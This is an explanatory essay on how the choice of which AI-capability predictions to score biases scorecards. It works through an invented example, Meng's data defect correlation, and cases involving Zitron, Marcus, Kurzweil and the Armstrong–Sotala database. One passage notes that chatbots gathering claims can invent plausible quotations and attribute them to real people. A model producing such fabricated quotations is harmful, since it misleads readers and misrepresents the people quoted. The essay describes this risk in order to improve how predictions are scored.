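# How to choose which AI capability predictions to score

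## What a prediction scorecard measures

A prediction scorecard is a list of predictions with a verdict on each, usually summed up as the share that were right or wrong. Several people and organizations keep them for artificial intelligence. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months and publishes grades for the previous batch. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged a year's worth of forecasts, mostly other people's. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checked the predictions of Zitron, a widely cited skeptic. Readers use the scores to decide whom to believe next time, so how the predictions were chosen matters as well as how they turned out.

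The most relevant predictions here are about language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is a system in which such a model uses tools over several steps to complete a task, such as booking a trip through a web browser or fixing a software bug. Critics have named many tasks that they say agents cannot do. Each of these statements is a claim, which here means a single statement by an identified speaker, on a known date, about what AI systems can, cannot, will or will not do.

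On the day of scoring, a "cannot" claim is refuted if someone has shown it false, for instance by publishing a run in which an agent does the task. It has held if its deadline passed without anyone showing it false. Otherwise it is open. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews a list of predictions, many of which have this form. He marks them NET, for "no earlier than", so "NET 2028" means the event will not happen before 2028. The claim is refuted if the event happens before then, and it has held if 2028 arrives without the event.

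From here on, we use an invented example in which 40 critics made 2,000 public claims between 2023 and 2025. Each was a claim that language-model agents cannot do some stated task, and 800 were known to be false by the scoring day. The refuted share is the number of claims refuted by the scoring day divided by a stated denominator, so it is 40% if the denominator is all 2,000 claims. Of the other 1,200 claims, some held and others are still open. A scorer who drops the open claims will therefore report a higher figure from the same facts, and a refuted share of 40% does not mean that the critics were right 60% of the time.

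### The claims behind the score

In practice nobody has a complete list of the 2,000 claims, so a scorer works from only some of them. In survey terms, the target population is all the claims that the scorecard's maker wants it to represent. In its guide *3.2 Sampling*, Statistics Canada asks survey designers to define the target population by kind of unit, place and period. In the invented case, the units are public "cannot" claims by forty named critics, and the period is 2023 to 2025.

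The sampling frame is the list of sources or claims from which the scorer draws the sample, such as a folder of newsletters or the results of a search. The guide points out that a survey that picks households from a list of telephone numbers excludes every household without a telephone. Similarly, a frame built from a text search excludes a critic who talks mainly on podcasts without transcripts. Frames can also contain too much. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* counts duplicates and wrong inclusions as errors, along with omissions. A list of claims will contain duplicates if the same essay appears on two websites, and a wrong inclusion if someone files a remark about chatbots under agents.

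A claim's inclusion probability is its chance of being included in the sample. In a proper probability sample, according to Statistics Canada's *Sampling*, every unit has a known inclusion probability greater than zero. When a scorer compiles a list from memory, the probabilities are unknown, and for most claims they are close to zero. Unequal probabilities are not a problem in themselves, but they cause an error called selection bias when they are related to how the claims turned out. If people remember refuted claims better than the rest, a scorecard built from memory will tend to show more than 40% refuted, even if every verdict is correct. One guard against this is pre-registration, which means publishing the claims, or the rules for choosing them, with an unalterable date before anyone knows or looks up the outcomes.

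### From a belief to a verdict

A prediction must get through several steps before it can count for or against anyone, and some predictions are lost at each step. Someone must believe the prediction and say it in public. The statement must then survive in some record, and a scorer must find it, quote it, and judge it checkable before giving a verdict.

Many beliefs are never stated publicly. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, argues that people speak up mostly when they think others disagree or when the matter seems urgent. In its example, ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector of predictions finds only the early dates. The group also compared public statements with surveys, where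 people answer because someone asked, and found that the median survey forecast was later by less than a decade. That is a rough estimate about a different question from what agents can do, but people plausibly stay silent there for the same reason. A person who mildly doubts that agents can do tax returns has little reason to publish the doubt. Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, adds that positions that leave no room for doubt are the ones that build a following. Public claims may therefore be bolder than the beliefs behind them, and a bold "cannot" is easier to refute than a hedged one. This doesn't bias a score that is explicitly about public claims, as in the invented case, but it matters to a reader who takes the score as a measure of what critics think.

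Statements that people do make can disappear. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) took a random sample of just under a million webpages from 2013 to 2023 and found 25% gone by October 2023. Of nearly five million Twitter posts collected in spring 2023, 18% were no longer publicly visible by mid-June. The vanished posts tended to come from newer accounts with relatively few followers, which suggests that an obscure critic's words are harder to recover than a celebrity's. Web archives preserve some of the lost pages. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's 5.4 million web addresses against the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old pages, and the share that nobody could retrieve fell from about one in four to one in ten. Pew could not share the Twitter data, so the check did not cover posts.

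A collector can also lose a claim while copying it down, and claims that AI "cannot" do something are more at risk. The entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test", which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. AI Impacts found that a dataset of AI predictions had treated the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor, the skeptic.

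A scorecard also depends on how its predictions were found and which ones were quoted. Luu's review began with a Reddit post attacking the predictions of Ed Zitron, a technology writer who has argued for years that AI progress is ending. The post appeared on a forum for enthusiasts of fast progress, and its author had picked high-profile failures. Luu wondered whether the selection was biased, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that didn't favor right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Zitron was still wrong on roughly everything, by Luu's account. But Luu was now relying on the predictions ChatGPT had found, and the probability that it would include any given prediction is as unknown as it is for the Reddit post.

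A score can depend heavily on which claims the scorer thinks are worth checking, as one of Zitron's predictions shows. The Redditor counted as refuted a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the source and found that Zitron had predicted either a collapse or a large new round of fundraising. The fundraising happened, so the prediction, read literally, was correct. Luu left it out, reasoning that a company whose costs exceed its revenue must do one or the other, so the prediction was close to a tautology. That decision is defensible, but it removes a correct prediction from a skeptic's record. A scorer who makes many such decisions needs a rule that someone else could apply without knowing the outcomes.

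### One person, a group, or an argument

People consult scorecards with at least three questions in mind, and a single percentage cannot answer them all.

Measuring Zitron's reliability requires a target population of Zitron's own checkable claims over a stated period, and the natural unit to count is the claim. Repeated claims complicate the count. In an earlier review of futurists, Luu read entire books by an author and generally stopped when the author began to repeat himself. Luu remarks that this rule would have ended a review of Zitron after a few predictions. When Zitron's defenders answered criticism by asking about all the AI promoters who had been wrong, Luu replied that the promoters' errors don't make Zitron any less wrong. That is correct for measuring one person's reliability, where other people's records are irrelevant.

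This does not show that skeptics are unreliable, because testing that requires a list of skeptics chosen without regard to their results. When an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, asked for names, one commenter wanted people chosen "in some random-ish way". The commenter admitted that if they had named the AI critic Gary Marcus, it would have been because they expected him to look bad. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes an attempt to avoid the opposite fault, choosing people because they were right. It describes asking a research firm to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because nobody could say they were famous only for having been right.

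Once the members are known, the refuted share can still be calculated over claims or over critics. Suppose that one of the 40 critics made 500 of the 2,000 claims and that 400 of those were refuted, while the other 39 share the remaining 1,500 claims and 400 refutations evenly. The pooled refuted share is 40%, as before. The prolific critic's own share is 80% and everyone else's is about 27%, so the average over critics is 28%. Both figures are accurate, but the pooled one mostly reflects the critics who make the most claims, while the average counts every critic equally. Anyone who says "skeptics are wrong 40% of the time" is probably quoting the first figure but thinking of the second. Real collections are uneven in this way too. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 41 statements since 2000 in one dataset of AI predictions, and 29 of them came from researchers in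 AI or in artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with the full range of human abilities.

A reader may care less about who made a prediction than about the reasons behind it. For example, they may want to know whether agents fail at long tasks because small errors pile up, and whether that argument has held up. The target population is then the set of distinct arguments in circulation, each counted once however many people repeat it. If 300 of the 2,000 claims restate one argument about one task, a single successful demonstration adds 15 percentage points to the pooled refuted share, but only one refuted argument to a tally of arguments. The verdict must also be on the argument itself, because a prediction can fail for unrelated reasons. Luu observes that someone with Zitron's exact record could have had reasonable grounds that did not pan out, and that someone could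 be right every time for bad reasons. In one case, Luu therefore judged the prediction and the mechanism separately and marked both wrong. Zitron had argued in 2024 that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, were as rare as they would ever get, and that performance had therefore hit its ceiling.

### The same rules for optimists

A prediction that agents will do a task by some date and a prediction that they will not are about the same event. Exactly one man can win the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, for example, so a rule that lets one side onto the list more easily than the other biases the score. Partial credit can bias it too if only one side's score is adjusted. The State of AI Report gives half a point when events approach a threshold without crossing it. This is reasonable, but a scorer who gives half a point to someone who predicted the crossing has to take half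 a point from the skeptic who predicted it would not happen.

Comparing optimists with skeptics requires choosing both by the same procedure and judging them to the same standard, which Taylor's and Luu's lists don't do. Taylor evaluated twelve predictions about 2025, most of them by people who expected rapid progress. Only one earned a plain "correct", and it came from a skeptic, Marcus. He had said that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Luu's page covers much the same period and leaves the impression that skeptics get nearly everything wrong. These results don't contradict each other, because Taylor and Luu chose their predictions differently. Taylor calls the list of new predictions a convenience sample and says of the evaluated ones that people who make notable near-term predictions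 are more likely to expect impressive results, while Luu set out to examine one man.

### Fair samples and wrong verdicts

Selecting predictions carefully does not make the verdicts on them more reliable. The clearest case is Kurzweil, for whom the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reported 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, in the version online at the time, and got 7%. Because both figures come from readings of the same list, selection can explain little of the 79-point gap, and a perfect random sample from that list would have reproduced whichever figure the scorer's standards implied. Scoring standards have a smaller effect on the State of AI Report's record. The report grades every forecast it has published once the forecast falls due, so there is no selection, but its 33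 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses come to either 48% or 57% depending on whether partials earn half credit. The report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

Disputes over whether a prediction came true are often about what a word meant. Brooks argues that Waymo's taxis are not the driverless cars people were promising in 2018, because remote staff can send a car instructions when it gets stuck. But when he scored his claim that fifty large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he relaxed the definition to include services like Waymo's, which made the claim easier to refute. Taylor also had to choose a definition when scoring a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Taylor ruled out the number of lines as a measure and judged the forecast false "in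 the relevant sense", but a scorer who counted lines might have disagreed. Luu thinks the Zitron review almost certainly contains several errors, and says that doing it well would take either one reader with unusual endurance or a team of people scoring independently.

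## How picking memorable claims, famous people and clear failures changes the score

Suppose a scorer in the invented example writes down whichever of the 2,000 claims come to mind. Refuted claims come to mind more easily, so the scorer records 20% of the 800 refuted claims and only 3.33% of the other 1,200. The scorecard then has 160 refuted claims and 40 others. On it, 80% of claims are refuted, twice the true share of 40%, although every verdict is correct.

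The general formula follows from the same steps. Let p be the true refuted share, a the probability that the scorer quotes a given refuted claim, and b the probability that the scorer quotes any other claim. Then a fraction pa of all the claims are both refuted and quoted, and a fraction (1 − p)b are quoted but not refuted. The refuted share among the quoted claims is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

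If a and b are equal, this is p. If they differ, odds are easier to work with than percentages, because the odds of "refuted" among the quoted claims are the true odds multiplied by a/b. In the example, the true odds are 2 to 3 and a/b is six, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Only the ratio matters, so a scorer who quotes 2% of the refuted claims and a third of a percent of the others ends up with 20 claims instead of 200, but 80% of them are still refuted.

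The table shows the score that different preferences produce.

| True refuted share | Refuted claims half as likely to be quoted | Twice as likely | Six times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 60% |
| 40% | 25% | 57% | 80% |
| 60% | 43% | 75% | 90% |

A reader can also work backwards from a score of 80% to estimate the true share of refuted claims. That share is 80% if the scorer had no preference, 67% if refuted claims were twice as likely as others to be included, and 40% if they were six times as likely. The reader can't tell from the scorecard which case applies, because it lists only the claims that the scorer quoted.

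### How much a biased list is worth

A more general identity gives the error for any list, however someone compiled it. For each claim, R is 1 if the scorer quoted it and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 if it was refuted and 0 otherwise. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the error of the list's average as the covariance of R and G divided by the share of claims quoted. The covariance is the average of the product RG minus the product of the two averages. In the example, 160 of the 2,000 claims, or 0.08, are both quoted and refuted. The scorer quoted 0.1 of all claims, and 0.4 of all claims were refuted, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.4, the 40-point error.

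The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the same error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the claims differ from one another. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. In a random sample it is zero on average. In the example it is 0.27, and multiplying the three factors, 0.27 × 3 × 0.49, again gives 0.4. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was chosen, but the recorded values, which on a scorecard are the verdicts, must be correct.

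Meng then asks what size of random sample would have the same average squared error as the biased one. A random sample of n claims has an average squared error of about p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.24/n here. The scorecard's squared error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two are equal when n is 1.5, so a score based on the 200 remembered claims is about as inaccurate as one based on a random sample of one or two.

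A scorer with a milder preference might quote 12% of the refuted claims and 8.67% of the others, giving 96 refuted claims and 104 others. The score would be 48%, only eight points too high, and many readers would call the list fair. But by Meng's measure the list is worth about 37 randomly chosen claims, so more than four-fifths of the work of checking 200 claims was wasted. Survey reports often quote a different "effective sample size", developed by the statistician Leslie Kish. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's figure accounts for the extra noise from unequal weights but not for selection bias. Reporting it would therefore not reveal this problem.

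The correlation in the milder case is only 0.054, but Meng's examples show that correlations this small or smaller can greatly reduce the value of a large sample. With a correlation of 0.05, data on half of a population are worth at most 400 random answers, even if that half is 115 million American voters. From a large survey around the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and having any answer recorded, which means that the survey slightly underrepresented Trump voters. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or some 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share about as well as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied the same measure to a poll for the 2024 election and found that the correlation cut the effective sample size by more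 than 99% in the biggest states.

The losses are larger in elections partly because the populations are larger. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is the correlation ρ times the square root of N − 1, where N is the size of the population. For 2,000 claims, this is about 12 standard errors with the strong preference and 2.4 with the mild one. If the critics had made 20,000 claims with the same correlation, both figures would be about three times as large. A small correlation does much less harm to a scorecard about a few dozen claims by one person, though a large one will still make it unreliable.

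Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every claim in the sample has R equal to 1. Pollsters can calculate it after the votes are counted. The equivalent for a scorecard would be a verdict on every claim in the population, or on a random sample of them.

This measure has limits. *Big data, big problems* (2021) responds to an article that used Meng's framework to criticize two very large surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. It objects that the framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias, and that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking a trend. The second objection also applies to scorecards. If a scorer has the same preference every year, so that a/b stays at six, a rise in the score from 60% to 80% reflects a rise in the true share from 20% to 40%. But a scorer's preference could easily change from year to year, for instance after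 a new model makes many old claims look silly at once.

### Adding more claims

If a scorer responds to an accusation of cherry-picking by collecting more claims in the same way, the problem gets worse, because the score looks more precise but is just as biased.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, September 2026) demonstrated this with data about language models. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses on a scale of 1 to 100. Every response has a rating, so the true averages are known. The researchers drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be picked as the others, then calculated averages and 95% intervals as if the samples had been random. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results over 63 groups of conversations. The bias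 persisted as the samples grew, and the intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between being picked and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029.

The same thing happens to the milder scorecard above. With 200 claims, the usual 95% interval around 48% runs from about 41% to 55% and just misses the true 40%. If the scorer doubles both probabilities and quotes 400 claims, the score is still 48%, but the interval runs from 43% to 53%. The larger f makes the second factor in Meng's identity smaller, but the scorer still favors refuted claims by the same ratio, so the correlation rises from 0.054 to 0.082 and exactly cancels that reduction.

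Having a machine judge the claims that the scorer skipped doesn't help either. In prediction-powered inference, a model guesses the outcome for every item, and a smaller set of human labels is then used to correct the guesses. Kawano and colleagues point out that the correction is itself biased if the humans labelled a biased selection. Someone might ask a language model to judge all 2,000 claims and then check 200 by hand. Those 200 can correct the model's average error only if the scorer didn't choose them because they stood out.

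### Failures that people remember

We invented the preferences in these examples, and we know of no measurement of a/b for claims about AI agents. But we have good reason to expect it to be above one for "cannot" claims, because refutations attract more attention. When someone posts a video of an agent doing the task, other people link to it and repeat the old quotation. If a claim holds, its deadline usually passes unnoticed. Open claims attract even less attention. The Reddit post about Zitron's high-profile failures fits this pattern.

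The preference can also go the other way. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate will remember the promises that fell through, and may well remember the skeptics who doubted them. Suppose that 40% of skeptics' claims and 40% of optimists' claims were wrong. A collector hostile to skeptics might be six times as likely to quote a skeptic's failure as a skeptic's success, but half as likely to quote an optimist's failure as an optimist's success. That collector will report that skeptics are wrong 80% of the time and optimists 25%. The whole difference comes from which claims the collector quoted, so checking whether each one was judged correctly would not reveal the bias.

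### Famous speakers

Choosing claims by famous people is different because a scorer can do it without looking at how the claims turned out. It biases the score only if famous people are more or less accurate than everyone else. Suppose the famous person is the prolific critic from before, who had 80% of 500 claims refuted, compared with about 27% for the other 39 critics. If a scorer picks 100 of that critic's claims and 100 of everyone else's, at random within each group, about 107 of the 200 will be refuted. The score would be 53%, which is 13 points too high even though the scorer didn't favor failures.

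The best-known evidence that fame and accuracy are related comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over many years. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues, possibly because confident stories make better television than heavily qualified ones. The same may not be true of AI researchers with large followings, but a scorer would need to check before treating a list of famous people as representative of the whole group.

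Fame from a single successful prediction is even more misleading. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used laboratory experiments and professional economic forecasts collected by the *Wall Street Journal* to study people who had correctly predicted extreme events. They found that such successes could be a sign of poor judgment overall. Someone who habitually makes extreme forecasts will get most of them wrong, but is also the most likely to be right when something extreme happens. For example, a person who makes 20 unrelated bold predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right, while a cautious forecaster may never have a success that anyone remembers.

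Picking famous people can distort a scorecard in either direction. If the scorer quotes the prediction that made someone famous, the person's record looks better than it is. If the scorer leaves it out and samples the person's other predictions, the record may be accurate for that person but will make the wider group look worse than it is, because the group's cautious members never became famous enough to be included. This applies whether the person is known for predicting a sudden breakthrough or for predicting that progress would stall.

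### Quotations that change on the way

Sometimes the claim on the scorecard was never made by the speaker, probably most often because a paraphrase made the original claim stronger. In 2022 Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander had a long public argument about what language models' mistakes show. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus complained that Alexander had put the words "prove" and "proven" in his mouth. In one of the sentences he objected to, Alexander wrote that, according to Marcus, the failures of GPT models "prove that purely statistical AI is a dead end". Alexander's post now has "provide evidence" in place of "prove".

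If the claim is that failures prove a dead end, one model of the same kind that overcomes them refutes it, but if the claim is that they are evidence for a dead end, that model only weakens it. A scorer who had copied the earlier sentence would have given Marcus a bolder claim, and probably a worse verdict, than his own words support. Claims copied from a speaker's opponents are especially likely to be overstated in this way, and opponents are also the people most likely to have collected them.

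Invented quotations do the same damage. They are a real danger when a chatbot collects the claims, because language models can make up a plausible sentence and attribute it to someone. Luu looked at the posts behind ChatGPT's list, and a scorer who skips that step can't know which quotations are genuine. The formulas above don't cover this error, because they describe which of the 2,000 claims get onto the list, and an invented quotation isn't one of the 2,000. If ten invented quotations are added to a fair sample of 200 claims, 80 of them refuted, and the scorer marks all ten as refuted, the score rises from 40% to 43%. That error is small for the whole group but could be large for a person with only a dozen entries.

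### Choosing one's own hits

People who list only their own correct predictions are using the formula with *a* set to zero. Someone who has made 40 predictions and got half of them wrong can publish an accurate list of 20 successes, but readers can't tell from it how often that person is right.

Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 are harder to score. They included that there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, that there would be no massive advance and no GPT-5 (or a disappointing one), and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. He later gave himself seven out of seven. A critic he asked to review the list gave him 3.25, and said that four was arguable and five would be a serious stretch. The critic counted more than 20 models at the level of GPT-4, and considered the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a massive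 advance. Marcus called the review uncharitable. He had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick when many people thought it was imminent, and it did not appear that year.

Marcus and his critic both scored all seven predictions, so the difference between 7 and 3.25 comes from their verdicts, not from selection. Selection becomes a problem if a reader treats the seven as a sample of everything Marcus has predicted, because one year's list can be unusually good or bad, and a forecaster is more likely to mention a good one. Marcus said he would respond to a balanced review of his predictions over time, going back to an article from 1998. That longer record would be a better basis for judging his reliability than either score.

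### Lists of what the current model fails at

Critics often make their case by listing tasks that the newest model gets wrong. Even an accurate list can mislead a scorer, because it makes the model look worse than it is when the list is published and the critic look worse than they are when the next model comes out.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis documented their lists for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, unusually well. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) includes all 157 tests they ran. In one, GPT-3 had to continue a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and it wrote "You are now dead." They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the tests to be difficult for the technology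 of the time. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game powered by a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably. The 45% success rate therefore covers only questions that a closely related system had already failed, and nobody can correct for this because they kept no record of how many they dropped.

Two years later, in *My Bet*, Alexander went back to these lists with a newer version of GPT-3. He gave it nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests, and it got five to seven right, depending on how strictly you mark the answers. He then tried six of the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and scored the new version 4.5 out of 6. He concluded that if you don't like an AI's performance, you should wait a year or two.

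In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by rerunning the whole list, which came to 80 examples after they removed duplicates and used only one setting of the model. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%. Some old failures had become successes, but in 2022 GPT-3 also failed some questions it had answered correctly in 2020, such as how many frogs were on a log after two left and three joined. Davis and Marcus argued that by testing only old failures, Alexander could detect improvement but not deterioration.

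This objection is correct, and chance is another reason that 4.5 out of 6 is much weaker evidence of progress than it looks. GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next, so even an unchanged model will get some of its failed questions right on a second attempt. As an extreme case, if a model had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, a retest of six of its failures would produce three correct answers on average, and four or more about a third of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect would have been smaller for GPT-3, and Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer version was somewhat better and gave fewer bizarre answers.

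In *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* (2023), a blogger gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted, and it answered every one correctly. Commenters worried that the prompts, by then famous, had been in the model's training data. If so, publishing them had made them a less fair test. Alexander had tried to guard against this in his own retest by also asking a similar question each time. One commenter on the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the examples and saw no drop in performance.

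Scoring this as 15 wrong predictions out of 15 for Marcus would be a mistake, because "GPT-3 fails this question" was true when he and Davis published it and remains true of that version of GPT-3. It becomes a refuted "cannot" claim only if the critic also said that later models, or models of that kind, would keep failing the question. A scorer who treats every listed failure as a prediction will find nearly all of them refuted after a few years of progress, whatever the critic believed about the future.

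In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that specific examples had been fixed, but he thought the real claim was about the general problems, which had not been. He said the models still lacked an understanding of the physical and social world, and that he and Davis could easily find new questions to break them. He offered to bet that they would find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, but Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win.

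Marcus is right that the general claim is the one to score, but his bet would have been a poor test of it. Two experts who can ask unlimited questions and report only the failures will find some in almost any system, and how many they find depends partly on how long they look. To learn whether the general problem is shrinking, we also need the number of attempts, or a set of questions chosen without checking what the model can do. Davis came closer to this in a later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He called the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", but added that they were the majority of the experiments and mentioned about ten correct answers that he had left out.

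Alexander instead made dated forecasts of his own. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and suggested beating a ten-year-old child as a possible test. This forecast can turn out to be wrong, and the result doesn't depend on which examples a critic happens to find, but it does depend on who writes the questions. Alexander had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. That comparison favored the child, because many of the questions were designed to defeat language models and nobody had removed the ones that a five-year-old could answer.

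### The same dispute about politicians

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem in fact-checking for more than a decade. Fact-checkers such as PolitiFact rate politicians' statements on a scale from true to false, and PolitiFact also shows the totals for each politician. Readers use these totals to compare how honest politicians are. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticized how fact-checkers choose which statements to check. Without a systematic procedure for choosing, the totals can't show how often a politician says false things or which of two politicians does so more often.

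Two politicians might each make false statements 20% of the time. If fact-checkers were twice as likely to check the first politician's false statements as the true ones, and six times as likely for the second, then by the formula 33% of the first politician's checked statements would be rated false, and 60% of the second's. Fact-checkers could produce this gap without being partisan, if they found the second politician's falsehoods more interesting.

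Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that fact-checkers who examine the same claims largely agree on the verdict, and Uscinski called the epistemology of fact-checking "still naive" in a rejoinder that year. Amazeen's evidence is relevant to whether individual ratings are reliable, but it doesn't answer the objection about selection, because fact-checkers could agree on every rating and still have checked an unrepresentative set of statements. Likewise, a second reader who confirms all 200 verdicts on an AI scorecard hasn't checked any of the 1,800 claims that nobody quoted.

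Fact-checkers have good reason not to sample at random, because most of what politicians say is too dull or too obviously true to be worth checking. Similarly, an AI scorecard that lists memorable failures can be useful to someone who wants to know which confident claims went badly wrong, as long as it doesn't give an overall percentage score.

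## The Armstrong–Sotala database and its revision by AI Impacts

Searching for predictions systematically depends less on memory than writing down whatever comes to mind. For the best-known systematic search for AI predictions, the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions, and they found 257 from 1950 to 2012. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, analyzed the collection and put the spreadsheet online. Other people used it to check their analysis, and one of the main findings turned out to be wrong.

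Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, wrote that Wang and Potter had searched the literature systematically. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, described an exhaustive search of the online literature. Neither description gives the search terms, the sites or the rules for keeping a statement, so nobody can repeat the search or estimate what it missed. But Armstrong called the list "necessarily incomplete" in an August 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*.

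### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction anything that should change what we expect of the future. Their 257 predictions therefore include philosophical arguments, such as that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. They analyzed only the 95 statements that gave some date for human-level AI, which they called timeline predictions. They left out conditional scenarios, plans for building AI, and a mixed category that includes arguments that AI is impossible.

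Keeping only dated statements removes many skeptics, and more from some decades than from others. Armstrong noticed that before the 1990s none of the dated predictions were for more than fifty years ahead. He explained that in the early days of computing, people were quite willing to say that AI was impossible, which gave him no date to put on his graph. Later skeptics were more likely to say that AI would take a century or two, so long timelines become more common on the graph partly because skeptics had started giving dates.

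Few of the 95 statements were in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" year, when the speaker supposedly expected human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the speaker gave a range, the stated year if the speaker gave it a 50% probability, and the median expert's date if the source reported several experts' opinions. Some speakers predicted something slightly below or above human level. Armstrong did not adjust their dates, because there were few such predictions and about as many below as above.

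Armstrong had to judge how to convert phrases like "within thirty years" into a single date. If someone said this in 2010 and meant a range, the midpoint is 2025, but if they meant an end date, the prediction is 2040. He read extracts from the sources to decide. His choices could partly explain the paper's most quoted result, that predictors tend to put AI 15 to 25 years away, because the midpoint of "within thirty years" is 15 years away and the midpoint of "within fifty years" is 25.

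When Armstrong released the spreadsheet, he encouraged readers in *AI timeline prediction data* to produce their own median dates. He provided a copy without his estimates for this purpose and told readers to choose their criteria before starting, which is good advice for any scorecard that depends on someone's interpretation of vague sentences. He also mentioned that the list included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

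### Experts and non-experts

In the 2012 paper, 62 of the 95 predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts. The dates in both groups varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, compared with 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had put human-level AI about as far in the future as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise added anything. They also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the speaker's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

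The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace, who worked on the data at AI Impacts, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had eight columns about how people had arrived at their predictions, including one for "expert authority". Grace found that 62 entries were marked in that column and 33 were not, exactly the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, along with non-experts who relied on what experts said. An expert who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared at least once in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there was an error.

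The 2014 paper repeats the finding because it came out before anyone noticed the problem. Even with the right column, the comparison would have shown only whether experts and non-experts name similar dates, not whether they were equally accurate, since no prediction on the list had yet come true.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again using AI Impacts' version of the data, which sorts people into four groups. One group, "AGI", is made up of researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

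| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

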